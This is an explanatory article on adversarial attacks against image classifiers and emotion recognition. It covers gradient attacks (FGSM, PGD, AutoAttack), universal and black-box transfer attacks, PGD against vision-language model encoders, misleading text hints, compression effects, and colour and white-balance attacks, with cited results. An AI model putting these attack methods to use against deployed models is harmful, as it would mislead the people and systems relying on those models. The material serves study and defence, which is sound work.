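# How small pixel changes, colour and lighting affect machine vision and emotion recognition

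## How a machine classifies an image, and what it means for it to be robust

An image classifier is a computer model that takes an image and gives a score to each label in a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "ship". The label with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with settings that a computer has tuned on many labelled examples. A classifier is robust to a change in the image if it still labels the image correctly afterwards. Many are not robust to changes that people overlook or automatically adjust for, such as a faint pattern across the pixels or yellower lighting.

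Emotion recognition applies the same methods to faces. A model takes a picture of a face and returns a word such as "fear" or "surprise", which describes the person's expression, not what the person feels. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* and note that some expressions, including fear and surprise, look very much alike.

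### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In the usual format these are whole numbers from 0 to 255, as Krishna (2026) explains in a University of Washington lecture. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, therefore contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which are the classifier's only input. Researchers often rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, which makes the smallest possible change to one colour channel of one pixel 1/255.

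The classifier turns this array into a short list of raw scores, called logits, one for each label. In a lecture at Georgia Tech, Batra works through a toy example with three labels and four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. For each label, the classifier multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. The "cat" weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, which gives a logit of −96.8. Other weights and constants give 437.9 for "dog" and about 61 for "ship", so the classifier picks "dog", the label with the highest logit.

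The weights also show how a small change to a pixel affects the logits. The second pixel has a weight of 1.3 for dog and −0.5 for cat, so brightening it by one step raises the dog logit by 1.3 and lowers the cat logit by 0.5. In a deep network, which has millions of weights in many layers, no single weight determines the effect of brightening a pixel slightly, but the effect can still be calculated for any given image. The gradient lists these effects for all the pixels, so anyone who can compute it knows whether to brighten or darken each pixel to raise a particular logit.

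To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers apply a formula called softmax, which Calvin University compares in its course notes to turning players' skill scores into their chances of winning:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for label i. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so 103, 102 and 100 would give the same result. With softmax, a label with a higher logit always gets a higher probability.

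Each image is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest logits are equal, so crossing it changes the top label. The boundary between two labels is flat for a classifier as simple as the four-pixel one, but it bends in a deep network. An image can be far from the boundary in almost every direction and still be very close to it in a few, and a space with this many dimensions has a great many directions to search.

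### Why one face gives many sets of numbers

A pixel does not record what a thing is made of. It records how much light reached one spot on the sensor, as Efros (2026), in *Radiometry & Color*, puts it to his students, and that depends on the lamp as much as on the surface. The standard model fits on one line, here in the form that *Joint Learning of Intrinsic Images and Semantic Segmentation* (2018) gives it:

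I(x) = R(x) × S(x)

I is the value at position x in the image. R is reflectance, the fraction of light that the surface reflects. S is shading, the light that reaches the surface, which depends on the lamp's strength, its colour and the angle at which its light lands. Light that lands at a slant spreads over a larger area, so a cheek gets darker as it turns away from a window, even though the skin has not changed.

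Suppose a patch of skin reflects 60% of red light, 45% of green and 35% of blue. Under a white lamp with a strength of 0.8 in each channel, the pixel's values are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.28. Under a yellowish lamp with strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, they are 0.48, 0.27 and 0.14. The change of lamp halves the blue value across the whole face, and for this patch the drop is about 36 steps on the 0–255 scale.

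The equation is an idealisation. *Reflectance Adaptive Filtering Improves Intrinsic Image Estimation* (2016) states that it assumes matte surfaces and pixel values proportional to the light. A shiny forehead violates the first assumption, and most photo files violate the second because cameras apply a tone curve before saving. The paper also assumes colourless light, but acknowledges that real indoor photographs often violate this, especially where there are several light sources.

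If a computer could undo the multiplication, lighting would be much less of a problem. Two pictures of a room taken from a fixed camera under different lamps have the same R and differ only in S. *Learning Data-driven Reflectance Priors for Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2015) uses this as a test, multiplying the reflectance from one picture by the shading from the other and checking whether the result matches the second picture. But the camera records only the product, so a value of 0.24 could be a pale surface in dim light (0.8 × 0.3) or a dark surface in bright light (0.3 × 0.8). "A pixel's brightness tells us nothing by itself", according to a University of Illinois lecture (2017), which locates the information in differences between neighbouring pixels, where the lighting is usually much the same.

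Programs that try to separate reflectance from lighting have to add assumptions. For example, *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors* (2025) assumes that reflectance is constant within patches, with few breaks between them. An ordinary classifier works directly on the product of reflectance and lighting, so any tolerance it has for a change of lamp comes from the variety of lighting in its training images.

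### The worst case and the average

People call a classifier robust in two different senses, and much confusion comes from taking evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Worst-case robustness concerns every change within a limit. Call the change added to the image, pixel by pixel, a perturbation, δ. Its size is commonly given by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single channel of any pixel, and the limit is the perturbation budget, ε. A frequent choice is ε = 8/255, or eight steps. A classifier f is robust in the worst case on an image x with correct label y if

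f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A single failure in that set breaks the condition. An input that someone has deliberately altered to cause such a failure is an adversarial example, and researchers have studied these in neural networks since 2013. The yellowish lamp above moved the blue channel by 36 steps, far more than a budget of eight, so even a perfect guarantee at 8/255 would not cover it.

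Average robustness is accuracy over a set of ordinary changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as the chance of a correct label when both the image and the corruption are drawn at random, ideally with each corruption as frequent as it is in the world. A corruption is an ordinary degradation such as noise, blur, fog, compression or a brightness change. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. They also measure flip probability, which is how often the label changes from one frame to the next as an image changes slightly. This is a weaker measure because it tests only consistency, so a classifier that keeps giving the same wrong label does well on it.

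An invented example shows how much the two notions can differ. A classifier is tested on every combination of 20 photographs and 20 faint noise patterns. For each photograph, exactly one pattern makes the classifier err, and it is a different pattern each time. The classifier is therefore right in 380 of 400 trials, an average accuracy of 95%. But if an attacker can choose the pattern for each photograph, the classifier gets 0 out of 20 right.

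Real classifiers behave much like this. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18, a common small network, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It labelled 94.85% of unaltered test images correctly. The researchers then tested each correctly labelled image 100 times with random noise of up to 8/255, and the label stayed correct in 97.64% of cases. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, accuracy over all the test images was 0.0%. A larger network, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters compared with the ResNet's 11.7 million, scored 98.46% on unaltered images and 99.3% under random noise, but also 0.0% under attack.

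Both results can be true because random noise tests random points near an image, while an attack searches nearby points for an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains this using the error set, which is all the inputs that a model gets wrong. Average robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside the error set. Worst-case robustness is the distance from the image to the nearest point in that set. If a thin region of errors lay right beside every photograph, average robustness would barely fall, but worst-case robustness would be close to zero.

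Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure in between. It counts an image as safe if the share of random perturbations that cause an error does not exceed a tolerance, ρ. In the invented example, the classifier mislabels every photograph under exactly 5% of the patterns, so it scores 100% with ρ at 5% and zero with ρ at 1%. The ResNet-18 passed the 1% test on 89.82% of the images it had first labelled correctly, but the attack made it misclassify those images too.

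The appropriate measure of robustness depends on whether someone is searching for errors. Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events, and Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable level. Both points hold when errors arise by chance, as they do with a camera in fog. They are much weaker when there is an attacker, who can use a rare failure as well as a common one if it can be found. Testers also cannot measure one kind of robustness and infer the other. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) reports from earlier research that worst-case robustness and robustness to random corruptions do not necessarily transfer to each other, and that worst-case robustness is much harder to achieve.

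### Accuracy, attack success and distribution shift

Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels on unaltered images. Robust accuracy is the share of correct labels on images altered by a stated attack within a stated budget, and it means little without those two details. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one network had 33.45% accuracy under a popular attack called PGD but 0.0% under another called C&W. Testing with PGD alone would have made the network look partly robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the tested one failed.

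The attack success rate is the share of attacked images whose label changes, but rates calculated in different ways appear under similar names. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 300 after it, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 30%. The attack made 600 correct labels wrong, which is 67% of the 900 images the model first labelled correctly, or 60% of all 1,000. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the 100 that were already wrong, gives 70%.

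These measures can move in different directions. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports three of them for networks trained to resist attacks and tested on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. One network's accuracy was 60.55% on clean images, 27.55% under attack and 49.95% under ordinary corruptions. A variant of the training method raised accuracy under attack to 29.08%, but lowered clean accuracy to 58.16% and accuracy under corruptions to 47.11%. Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to robustness. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared ways of altering training images and found that some raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, some did the reverse, and others moved both in the same direction.

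Ordinary failures come from distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Corruptions, a new camera and a new group of people are all examples. The shift can be large even when nobody is attacking the model, as when a model trained on evenly lit studio portraits is used with a dashboard camera at night. Average robustness is accuracy under a shift chosen by the tester, so the choice matters. ImageNet-C gives equal weight to its 15 corruption types, which include snow and JPEG compression, but they don't occur in equal proportions in any real camera's images. The relevant test set for the dashboard model is images of faces at night.

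## Pixel changes too small to see

Two groups described the effect in 2013. One of them, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, tested how a criminal could get a malicious PDF file past a machine-learning filter in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, but dating from 2013). They changed the file step by step in whatever direction lowered the filter's suspicion score, and pulled it back whenever it strayed too far from the original. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to get past one simple filter. The group also altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier read it as a 7. *AdversariaLib* (2016) reproduces the experiment, and the altered digit looks nothing like a 7.

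Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks that classify photographs. For a photograph x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The search was slow but succeeded on every image they tried. In one demonstration, they made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label randomly selected photographs as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

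The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave to a network called GoogLeNet. They shifted the photograph's colour values by the equivalent of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7% probability to "gibbon" with 99.3%, and people could see no difference between the two pictures. This is one photograph and one network from 2014, so it cannot show how often such attacks work.

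### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda picture with a much faster method than the 2013 search. Their method uses the loss, L, a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost in a straight line:

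L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient at input i, meaning how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker wants the largest possible sum, but may change each value by at most ε. Each term depends on only one δᵢ, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε, and if gᵢ is negative, to lower it by the full ε. The loss then rises by about ε Σ|gᵢ|. Written for the whole image, this is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

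x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, so a channel with very little influence on the loss moves as far as a highly influential one. This is because the ℓ∞ budget limits every channel separately, and the attacker gains nothing by leaving some of it unused. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that, in practice, the program also clips any value that falls outside the valid pixel range. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a variant for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label t. It subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for t, which makes t more likely. Either version needs only one gradient calculation per image.

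Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to alter images of handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes of this size are easy to see, but people can still read the digits without difficulty.

### Why aligned changes add up and random ones cancel

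The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows the attack on a small scale. Darkening the second pixel, whose cat weight is negative, and brightening the other three, all by one step, raises the cat logit by 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8. The dog logit leads by more than 500, so the image is still classified as a dog. A photograph has far more inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the attack is powerful because there are so many.

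In a linear classifier, a perturbation changes a logit by Σ wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on input i. If every change has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the logit rises by

ε × m × n

where m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so that n = 150,528, and suppose that m = 0.001 and ε = 2/255, or about 0.00784. The logit then rises by

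0.00784 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.18

Each input contributes only about 0.000008, but all the contributions have the same sign, so they add up. In the earlier softmax example, the logits were 3, 2 and 0. Adding 1.18 to the second raises it to 3.18, which makes that label the most likely, with a probability of about 53%.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by the same 2/255. About half the contributions raise the logit and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of n:

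ε × m × √n ≈ 0.00784 × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.003

If all the weights are equal in size, a typical random pattern moves a logit of 2 to roughly 2.003 or 1.997, which changes the label only if two labels were almost tied. (Uneven weights make this shift somewhat larger.) The aligned pattern has about 388 times the effect of the random one. To match it, random noise would have to change each channel by about 776 steps, but the scale has only 255.

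This is why random noise of the same size is mostly harmless, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. In earlier tests by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, crafted changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits barely readable to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

The 1.18 figure depends on the assumed weights. With a mean of 0.0001, it would be 0.12 and far fewer labels would change, although the ratio of 388 would stay the same. The sum is exact only for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave in a nearly linear way because designers choose components that are easy to train, but there are competing explanations.

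### Many small steps

FGSM's straight-line approximation becomes less accurate further from the original image. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that error rates on ImageNet rose only from about 63% to 69% as the FGSM budget increased from 2 to 32. One long step can go past a region of errors that several short steps would have reached.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes the short steps. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes it as a repeated form of FGSM. The procedure is:

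1. Choose a random starting perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current, already altered image.
3. Move every value by a small step, α, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Wherever the total change to a value now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, keeping all values within the valid pixel range.

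In one formula, where Π stands for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

The strongest setting in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) has a budget of 8/255, a step size of 1.2/255 and 500 steps. Suppose the gradient at one pixel value always points upwards. After six steps, the value has risen by 7.2/255. A seventh step would bring the increase to 8.4/255, so the projection cuts it back to 8/255, where it stays unless the gradient changes direction. Because PGD computes a new gradient at every step, it can follow a curved decision boundary that FGSM would miss. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack already combined gradient steps with a projection.

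### Why a weak attack makes a model look strong

PGD can miss errors within the budget if it takes too few steps or steps of the wrong size. It can also fail because of gradient masking, where the gradient near an image is almost zero or points in an unhelpful direction even though errors lie close by. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks trained on FGSM examples that were harder to fool for attackers who could compute the networks' gradients than for attackers who could not. The attackers with access to the gradients had more information, but the gradients misled them.

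AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) reduces this risk by running several different attacks, including one that uses no gradients. It sets their step sizes automatically, so a tester can't weaken the result by tuning them poorly. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) puts AutoAttack's running time at five to ten times that of PGD.

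The choice of attack affects how robust a classifier appears. MixedNuts, a classifier built to resist attacks, labelled 83.08% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 46.78% under FGSM, 44.71% under PGD and 41.80% under AutoAttack. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least 4.98 percentage points.

The gap was much wider for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy was 80.10% on clean images, 52.46% under FGSM, 9.67% under PGD and 3.82% under AutoAttack. These figures are less comparable because the listed budgets for FGSM and PGD differ slightly and none is listed for AutoAttack. On two other networks, AutoAttack left slightly more accuracy than PGD, which suggests that the budgets did not match. The mismatch matters little when comparing FGSM with PGD, because FGSM had the larger listed budget and still reduced accuracy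 far less.

Even AutoAttack can miss errors. Evans and colleagues measured 41.24% accuracy for a hardened network called DMAT under their own PGD attack, while the public leaderboard RobustBench lists 42.66% under AutoAttack. But the difference is small and may come from how the two tests were set up.

### One pattern for many images

A perturbation made for one photograph may do nothing to another. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many different images, usually without aiming at any particular wrong label, as *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) explains. To find one, an attacker can collect a set of images and look for the pattern that changes the most labels:

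maximise the share of images with f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Such patterns are easy to explain in a linear classifier, whose weights are the same for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. The worst perturbation was the sign of the weights, added for one digit and subtracted for the other. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in this way raised the error rate to 99%.

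In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so a universal pattern is a compromise between images. It can never do more harm to one image than the best pattern made for that image. But the attacker computes it only once and can then add it to every frame of a video.

### Attacking a model from outside

The gradient attacks above need access to the model's weights. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) calls these white-box attacks, meaning that nothing about the model is hidden from the attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can typically submit images and see the model's answers, but can't inspect its internals.

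One way around this is transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer was real but unreliable between small networks that read handwritten digits. Examples made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused errors 20.3% of the time in a network with two layers of 100 units, but only 6.6% of the time in the opposite direction. Random noise with a larger typical size caused no errors in either network. Examples made for a simpler classifier, which needed about twice as much distortion to fool, caused errors in both networks nearly half the time.

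The linear example suggests why a pattern made for one classifier can also affect another. Suppose that all the weights are equal in size, and that the second classifier's weights have the same sign as the first's on 60% of the inputs and the opposite sign on 40%. The pattern then moves the second classifier's logit by about 0.24, a fifth of the 1.18 by which it moves the first's. That is still nearly 80 times the effect of random signs.

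An attacker can improve the chance of success by training a substitute for the target model. In the method Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data, labels it by querying the target, trains the substitute on those labels, and attacks the substitute using ordinary gradients. The attacker then sends the resulting example to the real target. If the target returns scores as well as labels, the attacker can also estimate its gradient directly by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. Testing the inputs one at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single gradient, so practical methods change many inputs at once.

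### Vision-language models

A vision-language model is trained on images and text and can label or describe a picture in words. Many such models contain a vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of numbers called features, which the language part then uses. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* uses a version of PGD that targets the encoder alone. It maximises the squared distance between the features of the altered image and those of the original, so the attacker doesn't need to know the correct label. This version needs a random start because the distance and its gradient are both zero for an unaltered image.

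Studies set different limits on how much each pixel can change. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) uses 16/255, twice the common limit of 8/255, as a compromise between the attack's strength and its visibility, and runs PGD for 1,701 steps. An attack that often succeeds at 16/255 may succeed less often when the changes are too small for people to notice.

In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a white-box PGD attack on four image encoders. They compared accuracy on CUB-200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, with accuracy on the more general CIFAR-100. A classifier chose each label from the encoder's features.

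| Encoder | Birds, original | Birds, attacked | CIFAR-100, original | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP | 88.95% | 24.94% | 93.05% | 50.76% |
| CoCa | 79.89% | 23.40% | 86.94% | 52.23% |
| DINOv2 | 91.64% | 25.94% | 93.38% | 42.39% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 88.83% | 73.85% | 89.81% | 72.15% |

EVA-CLIP lost 64 points on birds and 42 on CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues suggest that bird species differ only in small details, so a slight shift in the features can make the model confuse them. That would matter for facial expressions too, since they also differ in small details. However, the ImageNet-trained network in the last row lost about 15 points on birds and 18 on CIFAR-100, so closely related classes alone do not produce a larger drop. Yu and colleagues suggest the training method and the quality of the labelled data as possible reasons, but they did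 not vary these one at a time.

The results and the surrounding discussion don't include a perturbation budget, so the figures show differences between encoders under one attack but can't be compared with results at a known budget such as 8/255. The experiment is also older than the 2026 paper, since the same numbers appear in its 2025 conference version, *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*.

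They also do not measure how commercial chat models respond. The 2026 benchmark includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash in other tests, but not in the gradient attack. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of these models private, so an outside tester would have to transfer an attack built on another model or query the target repeatedly. A failed attempt would be weak evidence of robustness.

In other tests in the benchmark, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-VL on multiple-choice questions about aircraft from 94.84% to 87.46%. A hint in the text that suggested the wrong bird species lowered its accuracy on true-or-false questions about birds from 71.49% to 28.69%, so someone who can edit the question may not need to change the image.

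### What compression does to an attack

Websites and messaging services usually compress images, often as JPEGs, which discards fine detail. Crafted perturbations are mostly fine detail, so earlier researchers treated compression as a partial defence. Evans and colleagues argue that compression can also help an attacker who alters the image afterwards. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 classified 9.67% of images correctly under an ordinary PGD attack, but only 0.98% when the images were JPEG-compressed before the attack.

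The proposed explanation is that stronger compression narrows the gap between the correct label's logit and its nearest rival, so a smaller perturbation can reach the decision boundary. In tests on points near 100 correctly classified images, stronger compression reduced the average gap, and fewer of the points kept the correct label.

The mechanism is plausible, but the main comparison is weaker than it looks. The paper describes the budgets as identical, yet it lists 2/255 and five steps for ordinary PGD, and 0.02 (about 5/255) and ten steps for the attack after compression. In some results, ordinary PGD was also the more effective attack. On CIFAR-100, it left a ResNet-50 with 0.12% accuracy, while PGD after JPEG left it with 8.91%.

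The networks trained to resist attacks give a fairer comparison. Evans and colleagues tested them with a stated budget of 8/255. DMAT's accuracy was 41.24% under PGD and 36.74% when the images were compressed first. Compression alone may have caused part of that difference, but the comparison has no result for these networks on compressed images without an attack. On ImageNet, a stronger JPEG setting alone lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.10% to 66.29%.

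Compressing an image after it has been attacked removes some of the perturbation. A ResNet-18 had 23.38% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images attacked with FGSM. When Evans and colleagues compressed the attacked images, accuracy rose to 45.86%, still far below the 79.26% it reached on clean ones. An attacker who uploads a crafted photograph to a site that compresses it may therefore lose part of the effect. Altering the file after compression but before classification avoids that loss.

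## Changes of colour

A photograph can turn greener, yellower or paler and still show the same things. Such a change alters most pixel values by far more than a budget of 4/255 or 8/255 allows. It also shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, so it adds little fine detail for JPEG compression to remove.

The simplest colour attack shifts the hue and saturation of every pixel by the same amount, while more elaborate ones recolour only some parts of a picture. Cameras also change colours when they estimate the lighting incorrectly.

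### One shift for the whole image

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, searched for uniform shifts that change a classifier's answer. They worked in HSV, which describes a colour by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from 0 at red through yellow, green and blue and back to red at 1. Saturation is colourfulness, and a saturation of 0 gives grey. Value is the largest of the three channel numbers, and the attack leaves it unchanged:

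new hue = (H + δₕ) mod 1

new saturation = S + δₛ, cut off at 0 and 1

new value = V

The "mod 1" makes the hue wrap round the colour wheel. For example, shifting the hue of a skin pixel of (180, 130, 110) by one third moves each number along by one channel and gives (110, 180, 130), which is green. The value is still 180, but the red channel has dropped by 70. The perceived brightness can change even when the value is fixed, since pure yellow looks much brighter than pure blue of the same value.

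For each image, the attacker tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts and stops when the label changes. The hue shift can take any value from the first attempt. The saturation shift starts at zero and its range widens with each attempt, because very grey or garish pictures look less natural. The search needs only the model's labels, so it works as a black-box attack.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a network called VGG16 fell from 93.6% to 5.7% when up to a thousand random colour shifts were tried on each image. The first shift, which changes only the hue, fooled the model on just over 14% of images. A single random hue shift is therefore usually harmless, but a thousand shifts nearly always include one that fools the model. The 14% figure doesn't show how often the model would fail in everyday use, because ordinary photographs rarely have their hues shifted by a random amount.

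Hosseini and Poovendran also attacked a network hardened by adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples generated during training. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, unsurprisingly, since its training covered only small perturbations. Training VGG16 on randomly colour-shifted images worked much better. Its accuracy under attack was 69.1%, although its accuracy on clean images fell to 89.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that such a network may still be vulnerable to other kinds of change.

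The attack also works on larger photographs. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, ran their own version on 3,000 ImageNet images and changed ResNet-50's label for 88.9% of them. Forcing a particular wrong label is much harder. Hosseini and Poovendran succeeded with 35.4% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, but Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, had a success rate of only 1.2% with the same method on ImageNet. An attacker can adjust only two numbers, which is usually enough to change an image's label but gives little control over what the new label will be.

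### The wrong white balance

White balance is the camera's correction for the tint of the light. The basic form multiplies each colour channel by its own number, called a gain. Under the yellowish lamp in the first section, a patch of skin had values of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.14. Gains of 1, 1.33 and 2 turn these into 0.48, 0.36 and 0.28, the values under the white lamp. But the camera often has to estimate the lamp's colour from the picture itself. If it wrongly applies the same gains under the white lamp, the patch becomes 0.48, 0.48 and 0.56, and the whole picture looks blue.

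Even a moderate colour error is large in the ℓ∞ norm. A red gain of 1.2 and a blue gain of 0.8 change the skin pixel (180, 130, 110) to (216, 130, 88). Red rises by 36 steps, so the perturbation is at least 36/255, which is nine times a budget of 4/255.

Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, measured how much white-balance errors matter. Labelled photographs with the wrong white balance are scarce, because people tend to throw them away, so the researchers had to make their own. They could not multiply the colour channels of a finished photograph, because cameras apply the gains to raw sensor values and then make further, non-linear colour adjustments. Clipping is a simple example of the problem. A value of 230 with a gain of 1.2 should become 276, but the file's maximum is 255, so dividing by 1.2 gives 212.5 instead of 230.

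Afifi and Brown instead learned the colour changes from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs. Each photograph had ten other versions, covering five colour temperatures and two camera styles. For every version, they fitted a formula that predicts the new colours from the original red, green and blue values, their squares and their products. To alter a new photograph, their program finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and blends their formulas, giving closer matches more weight.

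Applying these colour changes to ImageNet's validation photographs produced 491,010 test images, on which six networks lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. These averages include some mild changes, because one of the five colour temperatures is usually close to the correct one, so strong colour casts probably reduce accuracy more.

A second test used real camera settings. Afifi and Brown collected 518 raw files showing objects from the CIFAR-10 classes and rendered them as 15,098 images in Adobe Camera Raw, which closely reproduces a camera's own processing. Accuracy was lower with the wrong white balance than with the automatic setting, falling from 79.2% to 73.4% for AlexNet and from 46.7% to 40.4% for a smaller network, SmallNet. The researchers had removed automatically balanced pictures with a visible colour cast, so the test compared good white balance with bad.

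They tried two remedies. Pre-correction runs a program that removes the colour cast before the classifier sees the image. Augmentation adds colour-altered copies to the training images so that the classifier learns to tolerate them. The results for AlexNet were:

| Training images | Automatic white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
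| Corrected | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| With random hue, saturation and value changes | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| With random red, green and blue shifts | 79.1% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| With emulated white-balance errors | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Correcting the images beforehand recovered 3.8 of the 5.8 points AlexNet had lost. Augmenting the training data with emulated colour errors recovered 5.4 points, and correcting the images as well brought no further gain. Augmenting with random red, green and blue shifts came within a point of the result for emulated errors, so most of the benefit seems to come from varied colours in training, whether or not they are realistic.

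For SmallNet, pre-correction raised accuracy from 40.4% to 46.1%, and augmentation raised it to 49.6%, which is higher than the original network's score on well-balanced images. Augmentation also improved SmallNet's accuracy on those images, so some of the gain was unrelated to colour casts.

The benefits looked larger on emulated test images. On CIFAR-100, augmentation raised AlexNet's accuracy from 52.6% to 67.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 3.3 points. However, the same emulator produced both the training and test images, which Afifi and Brown acknowledge is not ideal. The camera test is better evidence of how well augmentation would work in practice.

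Augmentation does not help with every task. *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) compared ways to reduce colour errors in programs that estimate a scene's lighting from a photograph. Correcting the white balance only at test time gave the best results, while augmentation made the errors worse. This is likely because a lighting estimator has to estimate the colour of the light, whereas a classifier can learn to ignore a colour cast.

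### Recolouring region by region

A uniform hue shift can turn faces green. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed ColorFool to avoid such obvious changes. It first uses another network to find people, vegetation, sky and water in the picture, since viewers notice odd colours there. It then keeps people's original colours, changes vegetation, sky and water only within ranges that look natural for them, and can give everything else, such as walls and curtains, any colour.

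ColorFool works in the Lab colour space, where L is lightness, a runs from green to red and b runs from blue to yellow. It changes only a and b, trying random shifts, small at first and then larger, until the classifier's label changes. In a portrait, it would recolour the background and leave the face unchanged.

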